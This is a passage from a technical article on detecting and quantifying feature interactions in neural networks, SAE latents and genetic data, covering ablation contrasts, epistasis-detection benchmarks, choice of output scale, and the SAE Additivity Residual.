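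The table gives the results for A and B. The ablations start with both features on, except in the unused AND, where only one can be on, and in the floor model, where they start from A = B = 3.

| Model | Product term in a regression | Damage from ablating one feature | Four-run contrast | Average contrast over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Question answered* | *Does the combination account for variation on the data?* | *Does this output depend on one feature alone?* | *Does A's effect depend on B in this background?* | *Does it do so on average, if opposite signs can cancel?* |
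| Stand-in, C in the same layer as A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-in, C computed from A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | No estimate | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| Unused AND | No estimate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor, zero ablation | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor, mean ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the stand-in model, the regression describes the data correctly in both versions. Ablation finds an interaction only if the model computes C after the layer where the researcher intervenes. If C is already present in that layer, removing A and B there does not affect it. A null result therefore applies only to the layer tested, because the model may have combined the same information in an earlier layer.

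In the backup model, neither feature ever varies, so a regression cannot detect the OR between them. Ablating one feature at a time also fails to detect it, and only ablating both features reveals it.

In the switch model, the contrast for A and B is 1 when C is on and −1 when it is off. If A and B are also on half the time, a search based on average contrasts would detect interactions between A and C and between B and C, but not between A and B. The pair coefficients that Ma and colleagues calculate for SAE latents are also averages of signed contrasts. Their measure of what remains after fitting all pairs would at least reveal that single effects and pairs don't explain everything. In this example, single effects explain 25% of the variance and pairs another 50%, leaving 25% for the three-way interaction. Averaging the squared contrasts would detect the interaction between A and B directly.

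With a zero baseline, the Shapley index for A and B is 0 if C is on in the input being explained. If C is off in that input, the index is −1, because C is then off in every subset.

The interaction in the unused AND never affects the outputs on these data, so ablation alone can't detect it. To detect it, the researcher has to switch on a feature that is absent from the input, for example by patching in its value from another run.

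The floor model is purely additive on its data, where A + B − 1 is always at least 3. At A = B = 3, zero ablation gives 5 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 1, because the output can't fall below zero when both features are removed. Mean ablation gives 5 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 4 = 0. A replacement value r gives a contrast of 1 − 2r if r is between 0 and 0.5, and zero if r is between 0.5 and 3. Trying several replacement values would show that the interaction exists only far outside the normal range.

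### Detectors applied to trained networks

Simulated genetic data provide a harder test with known answers. In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict a simulated disease from DNA variants. In a visible neural network, the connections follow biological knowledge, so each variant feeds only into the gene or genes it belongs to.

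They used three methods to extract interactions from the trained networks. NID scores a pair of inputs by the smaller of their two weights into a gene node, multiplied by the importance of that node. DFIM changes one input and records how much the importance scores of the others change. PathExplain uses gradients to calculate how much one input contributes to the importance of another. For comparison, they ran two epistasis tests, MB-MDR and Epiblaster, directly on the data, and also used LGBM, an ensemble of decision trees.

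The measure of success was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every true pair above every false one. Precision is the share of reported pairs that are true, and recall is the share of true pairs that the method reports.

The first set of simulations contained pairs of variants that affected the disease only in combination. In 138 of 280 runs, at least one of the two versions of the network predicted the disease no better than chance, and van Hilten and colleagues excluded these runs. On the other 142, DFIM averaged 0.70, PathExplain 0.68 and NID 0.63. If we scored the excluded runs as zero, DFIM's average would be about 0.36.

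The detectors did much better when the network had learned more. Among networks with a prediction score of at least 0.6 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), DFIM averaged 0.98, PathExplain 0.95 and NID 0.89. Many misses therefore seem to have occurred because the network had not learned the interaction. Epiblaster, which needs no network, averaged 0.80, and MB-MDR beat the network-based methods in most simulations.

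The networks also predicted much worse when the two interacting variants were in different genes. Their wiring connects two variants to the same gene node only if both belong to that gene, so the networks had little opportunity to combine variants from different genes.

Another 384 simulations used more realistic DNA and four types of interaction, and in 288 of them some variants also had effects of their own. LGBM did best overall and ranked true pairs highly for three of the four types. MB-MDR and Epiblaster could not detect multiplicative pairs, whose effect grows with the number of copies of each allele. Every method did poorly on joint-recessive pairs, which have an effect only with two copies of the rarer allele at both places. MB-MDR did best on these, averaging only 0.39.

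In these simulations, a network could predict the disease from the effects of individual features without learning the interaction, so good prediction was weaker evidence that the network had detected it. More generally, an accurate model may not have learned the interactions in its data.

### Detection rates for quantitative traits

Listopad, Renjith and Peng (2026), in *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes*, compared methods that work directly on the data. They simulated 56 datasets, most with 1,000 variants and 1,000 people, and planted 144 interacting pairs. Each dataset had one type of interaction:

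- Dominant pairs change the trait if a person has at least one copy of the rarer allele at both places, which is an AND.
- Recessive pairs are a stricter AND that requires two copies at both.
- XOR pairs require at least one copy at exactly one of the two places.
- Multiplicative pairs require at least one copy at either place, and the effect grows with the number of copies.

The table gives the percentage of true pairs that seven of the methods found.

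| Method | Dominant (44 pairs) | Multiplicative (56) | Recessive (12) | XOR (32) | All (144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMMA | 100 | 16 | 50 | 62 | 55 |
| PLINK Epistasis | 100 | 12 | 50 | 41 | 49 |
| MDR | 48 | 50 | 42 | 72 | 53 |
| QMDR | 27 | 29 | 0 | 59 | 33 |
| MIDESP | 20 | 45 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| BOOST | 54 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 22 |
| EpiSNP | 25 | 0 | 67 | 6 | 15 |

PLINK Epistasis fits a regression with a product term, and REMMA also corrects for relatedness between people. Both found every dominant pair but few multiplicative ones. MDR, QMDR and MIDESP look for pairs that predict the trait well together, without assuming a product, and did better on multiplicative pairs.

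The columns are harder to compare than the rows because the strength of the interactions also differed between types. Recessive pairs had another problem: an average of only 2.6 people per dataset had the combination that triggers the effect. EpiSNP led on this type by finding 8 of 12 pairs, compared with 6 for PLINK and REMMA.

MDR and BOOST require a yes-or-no trait, so Listopad and colleagues chose a cut-off for each dataset and counted everyone above it as a case. The table shows the results for their stricter set of cut-offs. With a lower, uniform cut-off, MDR's detection rate fell from 48% to 9% for dominant pairs but rose from 50% to 64% for multiplicative ones. The threshold used to turn activations into on/off features can likewise determine which interactions are detectable.

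False positives were a bigger problem than the detection rates suggest. On the smaller dominant datasets, PLINK's mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.01. If PLINK found every true pair, that score corresponds to about 200 reported pairs for each true one.

Chance can't explain so many false positives. A dataset with 1,000 variants has about 500,000 pairs, and the significance threshold was 10⁻⁷, so a valid test should give about one false positive in every 20 datasets. Listopad and colleagues suggest linkage disequilibrium as a possible cause. A variant that people tend to inherit with an interacting one can seem to interact too, and a stricter correction for multiple testing doesn't address this.

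PLINK's ranking was often still useful. In the smaller dominant datasets it put the true pairs at or near the top, while in the larger ones their average position ranged from the top two to below 1,000th. BOOST reported far fewer false pairs but missed 78% of the true ones. When it did find a true pair, it almost always ranked it first or second.

Listopad and colleagues recommend running several distinct methods and following up the pairs that most of them report. This should remove many false positives, but it would also discard any type of interaction that only a few methods can find. PLINK and REMMA use similar regressions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between PLINK and MDR.

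### Recovering simulated epistasis from a network's slopes

In *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), the biology company Arcadia Science tested a method that uses only gradients. The company simulated 10,000 individuals with 64 loci and five traits, then trained a network to predict the traits. In four of the traits, each locus interacted with exactly one other, so 32 of the 2,016 possible pairs were true interactions.

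Alleles had the values −1 and +1, so the contribution of two interacting loci to the trait was

βᵢxᵢ + βⱼxⱼ + βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where βᵢⱼ is a quarter of the interaction contrast. The slope of the trait with respect to xᵢ is then βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ, which depends on the other locus. One gradient gives this slope for a single individual and can't separate the two terms. The Jacobian, the full set of slopes, can separate them when researchers calculate it for many individuals.

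If a share q of individuals have the +1 allele at locus j, the variance of the slope for locus i is

4q(1−q)βᵢⱼ².

A locus that doesn't interact has the same slope in everyone, so the variance of its slope is zero. Researchers can therefore look for interacting loci by computing 64 variances before testing any pairs. To identify a locus's partner, they average the slope separately for each of the four combinations of alleles at two loci and take the differences between the averages.

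In this test, the estimates ranked the true interactions almost perfectly but were about 86% of their true size. Arcadia Science suspects that weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small during training, caused the underestimate. Most pairs that did not interact had estimates close to zero. The test had no cut-off for calling a pair an interaction, so it gives no detection rate to compare with those above.

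The conditions were also very favourable, because the traits had no noise, the loci were independent, and all alleles had a frequency of about one half. For a partner that is on only 1% of the time, as an SAE latent might be, the factor 4q(1−q) is 0.04 instead of 1.

When noise accounted for 75% of the variation in the traits, the estimates for pairs that did not interact spread further from zero. Averaging over 25 networks removed most of these errors. However, the code drew new noise for every network, which amounts to measuring each individual 25 times. Researchers with one set of measurements could average out the randomness of training but not the noise in their data.

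The variance of the slopes would also give mixed results on the five small models. It would detect the switch, because the slope for A changes sign with C. The next step would then miss the pair A and B, because that step averages over C. The variance would flag the unused AND, since the slope for A is 1 whenever B is on. It would find nothing in the backup model, where both slopes are zero on every input.

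An earlier study, Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025), measured how much data a network needs before it learns interactions. Its network began to learn them once the number of training samples reached about 20% of the number of possible pairs. With more pairs than samples, it learned mainly additive effects. A detector could therefore correctly find no interactions in such a network even though the trait has them.

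*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each simulated test twice, once on the true function and once on a model fitted to data from it, because errors in the first test come only from the detection method, while errors in the second may also come from the model. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) describes tree ensembles that had learned interactions between stand-ins for the true pair, at about a seventh of the true pair's interaction strength. These interactions were real in the fitted model but false in the data.

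### How many pairs to test

An SAE with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs. If none of them interacted, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 6.4 million false positives. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which sets the threshold at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 6.3 standard errors from zero.

For a shortlist of 10,000 pairs, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 4.6 standard errors. Detecting an interaction of a given strength then takes about half as many inputs per pair as when testing every pair. With 100 inputs, testing every pair takes 12.8 billion joint ablations, while testing the shortlist takes one million, plus at most 1.6 million single ablations.

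Correcting only for the pairs on the shortlist is valid if the confirmation is independent of the screen, which usually means using new inputs. van Hilten and colleagues trained their models on 65% of a dataset on inflammatory bowel disease from 66,280 people, and took the top 100 pairs from each of seven detectors, out of about 754 million possible pairs. They then tested these pairs by regression on the remaining 35% of the data, and seven pairs were significant after correction. Using separate data protects against chance findings but not against phantom epistasis, where an unmeasured variant produces a false interaction. Phantom epistasis is a realistic concern here because several of the leading candidates were pairs of variants in the same gene.

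### Screening without losing redundant pairs

Shortlisting features by their single effects reduces the number of pairs to test but can produce false negatives. Keeping the top 1% of 16,000 latents leaves 160, which make only 12,720 pairs. The two features in the backup model each have a single effect of zero, so this screen would discard them however strongly they interact. Requiring only one feature in each pair to have a large single effect leaves about 2.5 million pairs and still misses the backups.

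The DFIM and PathExplain searches by van Hilten and colleagues examined only the 100 most important inputs, so they could miss interactions involving other inputs. Listopad and colleagues mention the alternative of selecting variants by their combined interactions with all the others. The variance of a feature's slope is one such measure, and it takes little compute to calculate. For backup components, conditional co-ablation is a better screen if the researcher already knows the primary components.

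A screen can also miss features if it reads activations at only some token positions. Guo and colleagues compared the effects of ablating single SAE latents with the predictions of a probe that read only the final token. In 213 of the 548 cases where zero ablation had a noticeable effect, the latent never fired at the final token, so the probe gave it no weight. Recording activations at every token would avoid this error.

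No single screen finds every type of interaction, so it makes sense to combine the lists from several screens and add some random pairs. If 1,000 random pairs contain two strong interactions, the full set of 128 million pairs could contain around 256,000, though an estimate based on only two examples is very rough.

### Confirming a candidate

For each pair on the shortlist, the researcher does the four-run test on new inputs. The model's output is usually deterministic, so the contrast on a given input has no measurement error. The uncertainty is about whether other inputs would give similar values.

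The contrast is also unlikely to be exactly zero in a large network, so almost any pair will pass a significance test given enough inputs. The researcher should decide in advance how large an interaction has to be to matter. *Beyond Interaction Scores* shows that a minimum size is not enough. When its method reported every pair above the minimum in one fitted model, it returned about three false pairs per run on purely additive data. Requiring the pair to exceed the minimum in two independently fitted models still let false pairs through in every run with tree ensembles. The method worked only when it also compared the details of each interaction across the two models. With a single trained model, the closest equivalent is to check that the contrast has the same sign and size in similar backgrounds on a second set of inputs.

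The researcher should then repeat the test with different replacement values and different backgrounds. In the floor model, an interaction that appears under zero ablation and disappears under mean ablation comes from a state outside the normal range. In the switch model, the contrasts form two groups, at 1 and −1, and a researcher who looked for what separates them would find C. Ablating at an earlier layer tests for the situation in the stand-in model.

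### Controls and planted interactions

Damage from ablation can be non-additive just because the model is breaking down, so candidate pairs need to be compared with other pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes a similar comparison for sets of features. Ablating nine selected latents together reduced accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%. Across 20 random sets of nine latents with similar activation frequency and strength, accuracy after ablation averaged 93.6%, so the damage was specific to the selected latents.

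This comparison shows that the set matters but not that its members interact. To test for interaction, the researcher should choose control pairs whose single effects are also similar to the candidates', and compare contrasts rather than total damage. If the control pairs' contrasts are as large as the candidates', the likely cause is a general one, such as a limit on how far the output can fall.

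Another useful control is a feature that is strongly correlated with a candidate but has no effect on the output. In simulations, the detector in *SAILS* (2026) classified such a feature as not interacting. The detector produced slightly more false positives when the true function contained interactions among more than two features.

Controls measure false positives, but a researcher who reports that no interactions exist also needs to know how many the method would have missed. Kendiukhov tested 20 pairs of SAE features from the same biological pathways. The joint effect was typically 74% of the sum of the single effects and never exceeded that sum. Even if the joint effect exceeded the sum in 14% of such pairs, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

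Adding known interactions to a dataset gives a direct estimate of a method's miss rate. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for audits that test whether a language model's answers depend on combinations of personal attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation. The benchmark starts with real answers from three models and builds datasets that keep the effects of individual attributes but contain no interactions, so any interaction a method reports is a false positive. It then shifts the answers for a few combinations by a known amount and counts how many of those combinations each method finds.

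The same approach would work for a list of SAE latents. The researcher could add a small product of two latents to the recorded outputs and see whether the screen shortlists that pair. To test the confirmation step, the researcher would have to add the product inside the model, so that it also changes when the latents are ablated. Planting OR and XOR pairs as well as AND pairs would show which types the procedure tends to miss.

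## Stating how strong an interaction is

After a pair passes these checks, the researcher still has to state how strongly the two features interact. Changing the unit can change the measured strength, including its sign.

### One filter on five scales

Suppose a spam filter calculates the log-odds that a message is spam as −4 + 2A + 2B, where A is 1 if the message contains "free" and B is 1 if it contains "prize". The table shows the filter's output on five scales.

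| Output | Neither word | One word | Both words | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| Blocked if the probability is above 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Blocked if the probability is above 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In log-odds, each word adds 2 whether or not the other is there. In probability, the first word adds 0.10 and the second adds 0.38, so the words seem to reinforce each other. In log-probability they seem partly redundant, because the first word makes spam 6.6 times as probable and the second only 4.2 times. Depending on its cut-off, the same filter can behave like AND or like OR. The spam filter in the first section, which blocks only messages with both words, could therefore be purely additive until its final decision.

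The contrast in probability also depends on the starting log-odds, because the curve that turns log-odds into probability bends upward below 50% and downward above it. The same two words would have a contrast of −0.28 if the log-odds started at 0 instead of −4, and exactly 0 if they started at −2. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model of how people choose social ties. A small push towards one option changes its probability p roughly in proportion to p(1−p), so anything that changes p also changes the effect of every other push.

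Researchers can't avoid the problem by looking for a neutral scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Suppose the probability is p₁₁ with both features on, p₁₀ with only the first on, p₀₁ with only the second on and p₀₀ with neither on. A contrast of zero in probability means p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀, and a contrast of zero in log-probability means p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, so both contrasts can be zero only if at least one of the features has no effect.

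### Null models in genetics

Geneticists face the same choice when they predict a double mutant's phenotype from those of two single mutants. The null model gives the phenotype expected if the mutations don't interact, and the interaction is the deviation from it. Population geneticists moved from Fisher's additive null model to a multiplicative one for fitness in the late 1960s, because loci with multiplicative effects evolve independently of each other.

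Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared four definitions on the growth rates of yeast. Suppose two single mutants each grow at 0.8 times the normal rate and the double mutant grows at 0.64. The Product definition predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so there is no interaction. The Additive definition predicts 0.60, which makes the interaction +0.04. The Min definition predicts that the double mutant will grow as fast as the slower single mutant, at 0.8, which makes it −0.16. (The fourth definition, Log, never differs from Product by more than 0.02 for harmful mutations.)

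Just over half of the 13,901 synergistic interactions then recorded for yeast came from studies that used the Min definition. In a sample of 296 pairs of harmful mutations, the typical deviation was negative under Min and positive under the other three definitions. The choice of definition made no detectable difference when both mutations were mild, with growth above 90% of normal.

Mani and colleagues reasoned that few pairs of genes share a specific function, so a good definition of interaction should give most pairs a value close to zero. They concluded that the Product definition identifies functionally related genes better than Min. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* applies the same rule that most pairs should count as non-interacting. This rule is harder to justify for a neural network, because researchers often want to find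 out how common interactions are, and choosing the scale that makes them rare would determine the answer in advance.

Checking how effects combine on average is less circular. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* (2013) reports that the logarithm of a double mutant's relative growth rate is, on average, the sum of the logarithms for the single mutants. This supports a multiplicative null model without assuming that any particular pair is free of interaction.

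Researchers should measure deviation from a null model on the same scale as the model itself. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, criticise a common formula that predicts a product and then subtracts it from the observed value. For pairs of genes, this formula gives the interaction the same sign as the ratio of observed to predicted would, but a different size. For three genes, the signs can also differ, as they did in about 28% of simulated triples. When Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast as ratios, 12% changed sign. Researchers who predict accuracy after a joint ablation by multiplying the accuracies after single ablations could make the same mistake.

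### Global nonlinearities and specific interactions

Fisher thought that geneticists could usually find a transformation of the trait that made the effects additive. For one pair of features, the contrast compares f(1,1) + f(0,0) with f(1,0) + f(0,1). An increasing transformation can reduce a nonzero contrast to zero only if one of these sums contains both the highest and the lowest output, which requires each feature's effect to have the same direction whether the other feature is on or off.

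XOR fails this test because each effect reverses, and exact AND and OR fail because an effect vanishes. The two weight rows in SmolLM2 also fail. Removing row 749 alone slightly raises the loss, but removing it once row 161 is gone greatly lowers the loss, so no rescaling of the loss can eliminate the interaction.

The primary and backup heads in GPT-2 small pass the test because removing either group lowers the margin of the right name whether or not the other is present. Some transformation of the margin would therefore make their effects additive, but nobody has an independent reason to use it. So being able to remove one pair's interaction by rescaling is weak evidence that the interaction was only a matter of scale.

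The evidence is better when one transformation works for many pairs. Faure and Lehner (2024), in *MoCHI*, distinguish global epistasis, which depends only on the size of the combined effects, from specific epistasis, which depends on which mutations are combined. Their software adds up the effects of mutations on a hidden quantity, passes the sum through a curve, and can fit specific interactions at the same time. When two proteins bind, for example, mutations may add to the binding energy ΔG, but an experiment measures the fraction of protein that is bound, which is

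1/(1 + e^(ΔG/RT)),

where T is the temperature and R is a constant. This is the curve that turns log-odds into probability, with −ΔG/RT as the log-odds. (Faure and Lehner use "phantom epistasis" for interaction terms that become unnecessary once the curve is in the model, which is a different problem from the hidden variants described earlier.)

A researcher can do something similar with a trained model by plotting the joint effect of many pairs against the sum of their single effects. If the points lie on one curve, a global nonlinearity can account for them. If pairs with the same sum have very different joint effects, at least some of the interactions are specific.

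Interactions can remain after correcting for a global nonlinearity. In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations in a fluorescent protein. After this correction, they still found 260 significant terms, some involving seven mutations.

### Which scale suits a model's output

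Logit differences are a sensible default for questions about a language model's computation. The final step before the logits is linear, so contributions to the residual stream add up in the logits, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. The difference between two tokens' logits is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so converting logits to probabilities adds no interaction to it. However, one token's log-odds against all the others can contain an interaction even when every logit is additive.

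A logit difference can mislead when the model assigns both tokens very low probability, because even a large change in it may then have almost no effect on the generated text. For reasons like this, *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports probability differences, which always lie between −1 and 1, are easier to compare across prompts and can cover a set of acceptable answers, such as every year after a given one.

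Probability is the right scale for questions about consequences. If each of two features makes a harmful answer more likely, the contrast in probability is the number of extra harmful answers per query beyond the sum of their separate effects. This holds even if the features never interact inside the model.

Log-probability is suitable when the quantity of interest is the loss, which is its negative. Its null model assumes that each feature multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, which is impossible when the product would exceed 1. If two features each triple a probability of 0.2, the predicted probability with both present is 1.8, so the contrast has to be negative.

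Accuracy is the hardest scale to interpret because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. The last two rows of the spam table show how a cut-off can turn an additive score into AND or OR.

### Summarising contrasts across inputs

A single contrast describes the interaction on one input. To describe it across many inputs, researchers need a summary, which always discards some information. The table compares three invented pairs of features.

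| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast on each input | 0.2 always | +1 on half, −1 on half | 20 on 1%, 0 on the rest |
| Signed mean | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Root mean square | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

The signed mean misses Pair 2. The mean absolute value detects it but, like the signed mean, can't distinguish a weak, constant interaction from a strong, rare one. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared contrast) separates all three, but doesn't show whether an interaction is positive or negative. Shapley indices are also signed means, and they can give different results because they weight the backgrounds differently.

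A share of variance has no unit, so it can be compared across outputs on different scales. However, it depends on how often the features are on, and it does not show how much the output varies in total.

The H-statistic is a widely used share of this kind, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It uses partial dependence, the model's average output when the researcher fixes one or two features and lets the others take their values from the data. Let F_j and F_k be the partial dependence on each feature alone and F_jk on both, each shifted to average zero. Then

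H² = Σ(F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / ΣF_jk²,

where the sums run over the data. For two independent on/off features that are the model's only inputs, H² is the interaction share of the variance. If each feature is on 1% of the time, H is 0.99 for AND and 0.07 for OR, although the contrast has a size of 1 in both cases.

The denominator of H covers only the pair's own effects, so H stays the same when the numerator and denominator shrink together, as *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns. If a pair has almost no effect, small errors in the fitted model can produce a large H. For example, in a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H ranked two pairs of irrelevant variables above the only pair that interacted.

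Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, avoid small denominators by dropping the denominator. They report the root mean square of F_jk − F_j − F_k, which has the same unit as the output, and use log-odds for yes-or-no predictions. The root mean square is 0.0099 for both the AND and OR pairs above. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's output when only influential interactions matter.

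H can also miss an interaction when features are correlated. Suppose two features are always equal, each is on half the time, and the model computes AND. On the data, F_jk is 0.5 when both are on and −0.5 when both are off. Each single-feature function is 0.25 when its feature is on and −0.25 when it is off, so the two add up to F_jk and H is 0. H can also exceed 1, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes. There is no accepted threshold for a strong interaction.

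### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma and colleagues designed a share of variance specifically for SAE latents. For each prompt, they take the K most active latents at one layer and token. Latent i contributes its activation multiplied by its decoder direction, which we can write as δᵢ. To test a subset S, they subtract the contributions of the selected latents outside S from the activation h:

h(S) = h − (sum of δᵢ over the selected latents not in S).

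The model then continues from h(S), and g(S) is the resulting score, such as a logit difference. The rest of the activation, including the SAE's reconstruction error, stays fixed, so keeping all K latents gives exactly the original output.

An approximation of order 1 predicts g(S) from a constant plus one number for each latent that is kept. Order 2 adds a number for each pair. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) of order r is the share of variance that the best approximation of that order leaves unexplained:

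SARᵣ = (average squared error of the best order-r approximation) / (variance of g).

If SAR₁ is 0.05, individual effects explain 95% of the variation across subsets.

The main theorem connects this share to interaction contrasts. Suppose each latent is kept independently with probability p. For a set B of latents, let Δ_B be their joint contrast, which for a pair is the usual interaction contrast, and let |B| be the number of latents in B. Then

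SARᵣ = Σ [p(1−p)]^|B| · (average Δ_B)² / (variance of g),

where the sum covers every set with more than r latents and the average runs over subsets of the other latents.

The proof extends the earlier split of the variance from two features to K. Dividing each latent's variable by √(p(1−p)) gives it a variance of 1. The output's variance is then the sum of the squared weights on the products of these variables, where the weight for a set B is [p(1−p)]^(|B|/2) times B's average contrast.

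At p = 1/2, each pair contributes the square of its average contrast divided by 16 times the variance. For AND with only two latents, the contrast is 1 and the variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is 1/3, the interaction share calculated earlier.

Ma and colleagues also prove that SARᵣ limits how badly the best order-r approximation can misrank subsets. The pairs of subsets that it ranks wrongly account for at most a fraction SARᵣ of the sum of squared score differences over all pairs.

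### Results for 18 settings and for steering

The main experiments tested six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), for 18 settings in total. With 16 latents, each prompt has 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them, fitted the approximations on 256 and tested them on the other 128. The score was always a logit or a logit difference. The median SAR₁ ranged from about 1.5% for the name task in Mistral to about 8% for gendered pronouns in Llama.

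The SAE latents had a lower residual than random rotations in all 18 settings. The gap was largest for gendered pronouns in Mistral, where the residual was 2.4% for the latents and 14.1% for the rotations. For "greater than" comparisons in the same model, the residuals were 6.5% and 6.6%, and the latents had the lower residual on only 54% of prompts.

Adding pair terms improved predictions on the held-out subsets. Rank fidelity in the table is the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores. Selection regret is how much worse the actual score is when choosing the subset with the best predicted score instead of the actual best, divided by the range of scores.

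| | Individual effects | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity, average of 18 settings | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Selection regret, average of 18 settings | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Rank fidelity, steering | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Unexplained share, steering | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Individual effects alone were enough to rank subsets almost perfectly in the 18 settings, so the pair terms mattered mainly for choosing the best subset.

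The steering test added combinations of 16 published directions to Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Individual effects explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy. This doesn't show that steering directions interact more than naturally active latents do, because measuring accuracy instead of logits can create interactions by itself, and the directions also passed through more layers where they could combine.

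The improvement in steering was also uneven. When Ma and colleagues analysed the 14 subject areas separately, adding pair terms increased the unexplained share in five of them. In law, it rose from 0.77 to 0.93.

### Why the residual depends on the set-up

SAR depends on the model, the set of units and the intervention. If the rest of the model is linear over the tested activations, SAR₁ is zero for any choice of units. Otherwise it can depend on which units are chosen. For example, suppose a model's output is the sum of two neurons, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero if it isn't. If one unit contributes (1, 0) to the two inputs and another contributes (0, 1), the output is 2 with both units, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the contrast is 0. If the units instead contribute (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which have the same total of (1, 1), the output is 2 with both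 units or either alone and 0 with neither, so the contrast is −2.

The inclusion probability p affects the weights in the formula, the backgrounds over which the contrasts are averaged, and the total variance. For an AND pair, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the interaction's share of the variance from 33% to 14%.

Weaker interventions usually produce smaller residuals. If a researcher removes only half of each contribution, individual effects shrink to about half and pair interactions to about a quarter, as long as the changes are small. The interaction variance falls to about a sixteenth and the additive variance to about a quarter, so the interaction share of the variance falls to about a quarter. Ma and colleagues found that removing half of each contribution instead of all of it lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings. The fall can be much steeper when full removal breaks the model,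 as with the two weight rows in DNABERT-2.

The residual also depends on the layer and the number of units. For a simple copying task in Gemma-3 4B, SAR₁ fell from 11% at layer 9 to 1% at layer 29. It also fell at later layers for random rotations in eight of nine comparisons across tasks and models, probably because less computation remains in which features can interact. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number of units, K, from 6 to 20 raised SAR₁ for "greater than" comparisons from 4.6% to 8.7%. Two published residuals are therefore comparable only if all these choices match.

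### Noise and variation between prompts

A contrast combines four measurements, so if each has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the contrast has a standard deviation of 2σ. A model's logits are usually deterministic, but sampled answers, scores from a human or AI judge, and ablations with random replacement values add noise.

Using the same prompts in all four runs removes much unwanted variation. Suppose a logit margin has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, while the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average contrast is then 0.4 with 100 different prompts for each run, but 0.05 with the same 100 prompts in every run.

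Noise also biases some summaries. If the true contrast is always zero but each measurement has noise with standard deviation s, the mean absolute value will be about 0.8s. A researcher can estimate this floor by repeating the unaltered measurements or by testing pairs that can't interact.

Averaging over backgrounds reduces noise in a signed mean. With 13 mutations, a pair's contrast has 2,048 backgrounds, and averaging over them makes the standard error about 45 times smaller. In the fluorescent protein, the 260 significant averaged terms reproduced the brightness of all the variants with an R² of 0.98. When Poelwijk and colleagues used the blue parent protein as the only reference, 31 terms were significant and R² was −0.04, worse than predicting the average brightness for every variant.

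Even exact measurements vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and for a gradient-based estimate it often exceeded the mean. They recommend bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing a new set of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and recalculating the result. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the average.

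An interval over prompts can still be too narrow if the prompts share a few templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that GPT-2 small used almost completely different connections for two groups of templates in the same grammar task. A thousand prompts from one group would give a precise estimate that might not apply to the other. The interval accounts for this variation if the bootstrap resamples whole templates and there are enough of them.

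Ratios can be misleading when the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues studied a score that divides a circuit's error by the change in the full model's behaviour. The most extreme scores came mainly from prompts on which the behaviour hardly changed, not from defects in the circuit. A per-prompt share of variance can mislead in the same way, so it helps to report the variance itself as well.

### Testing a pair term on held-out data

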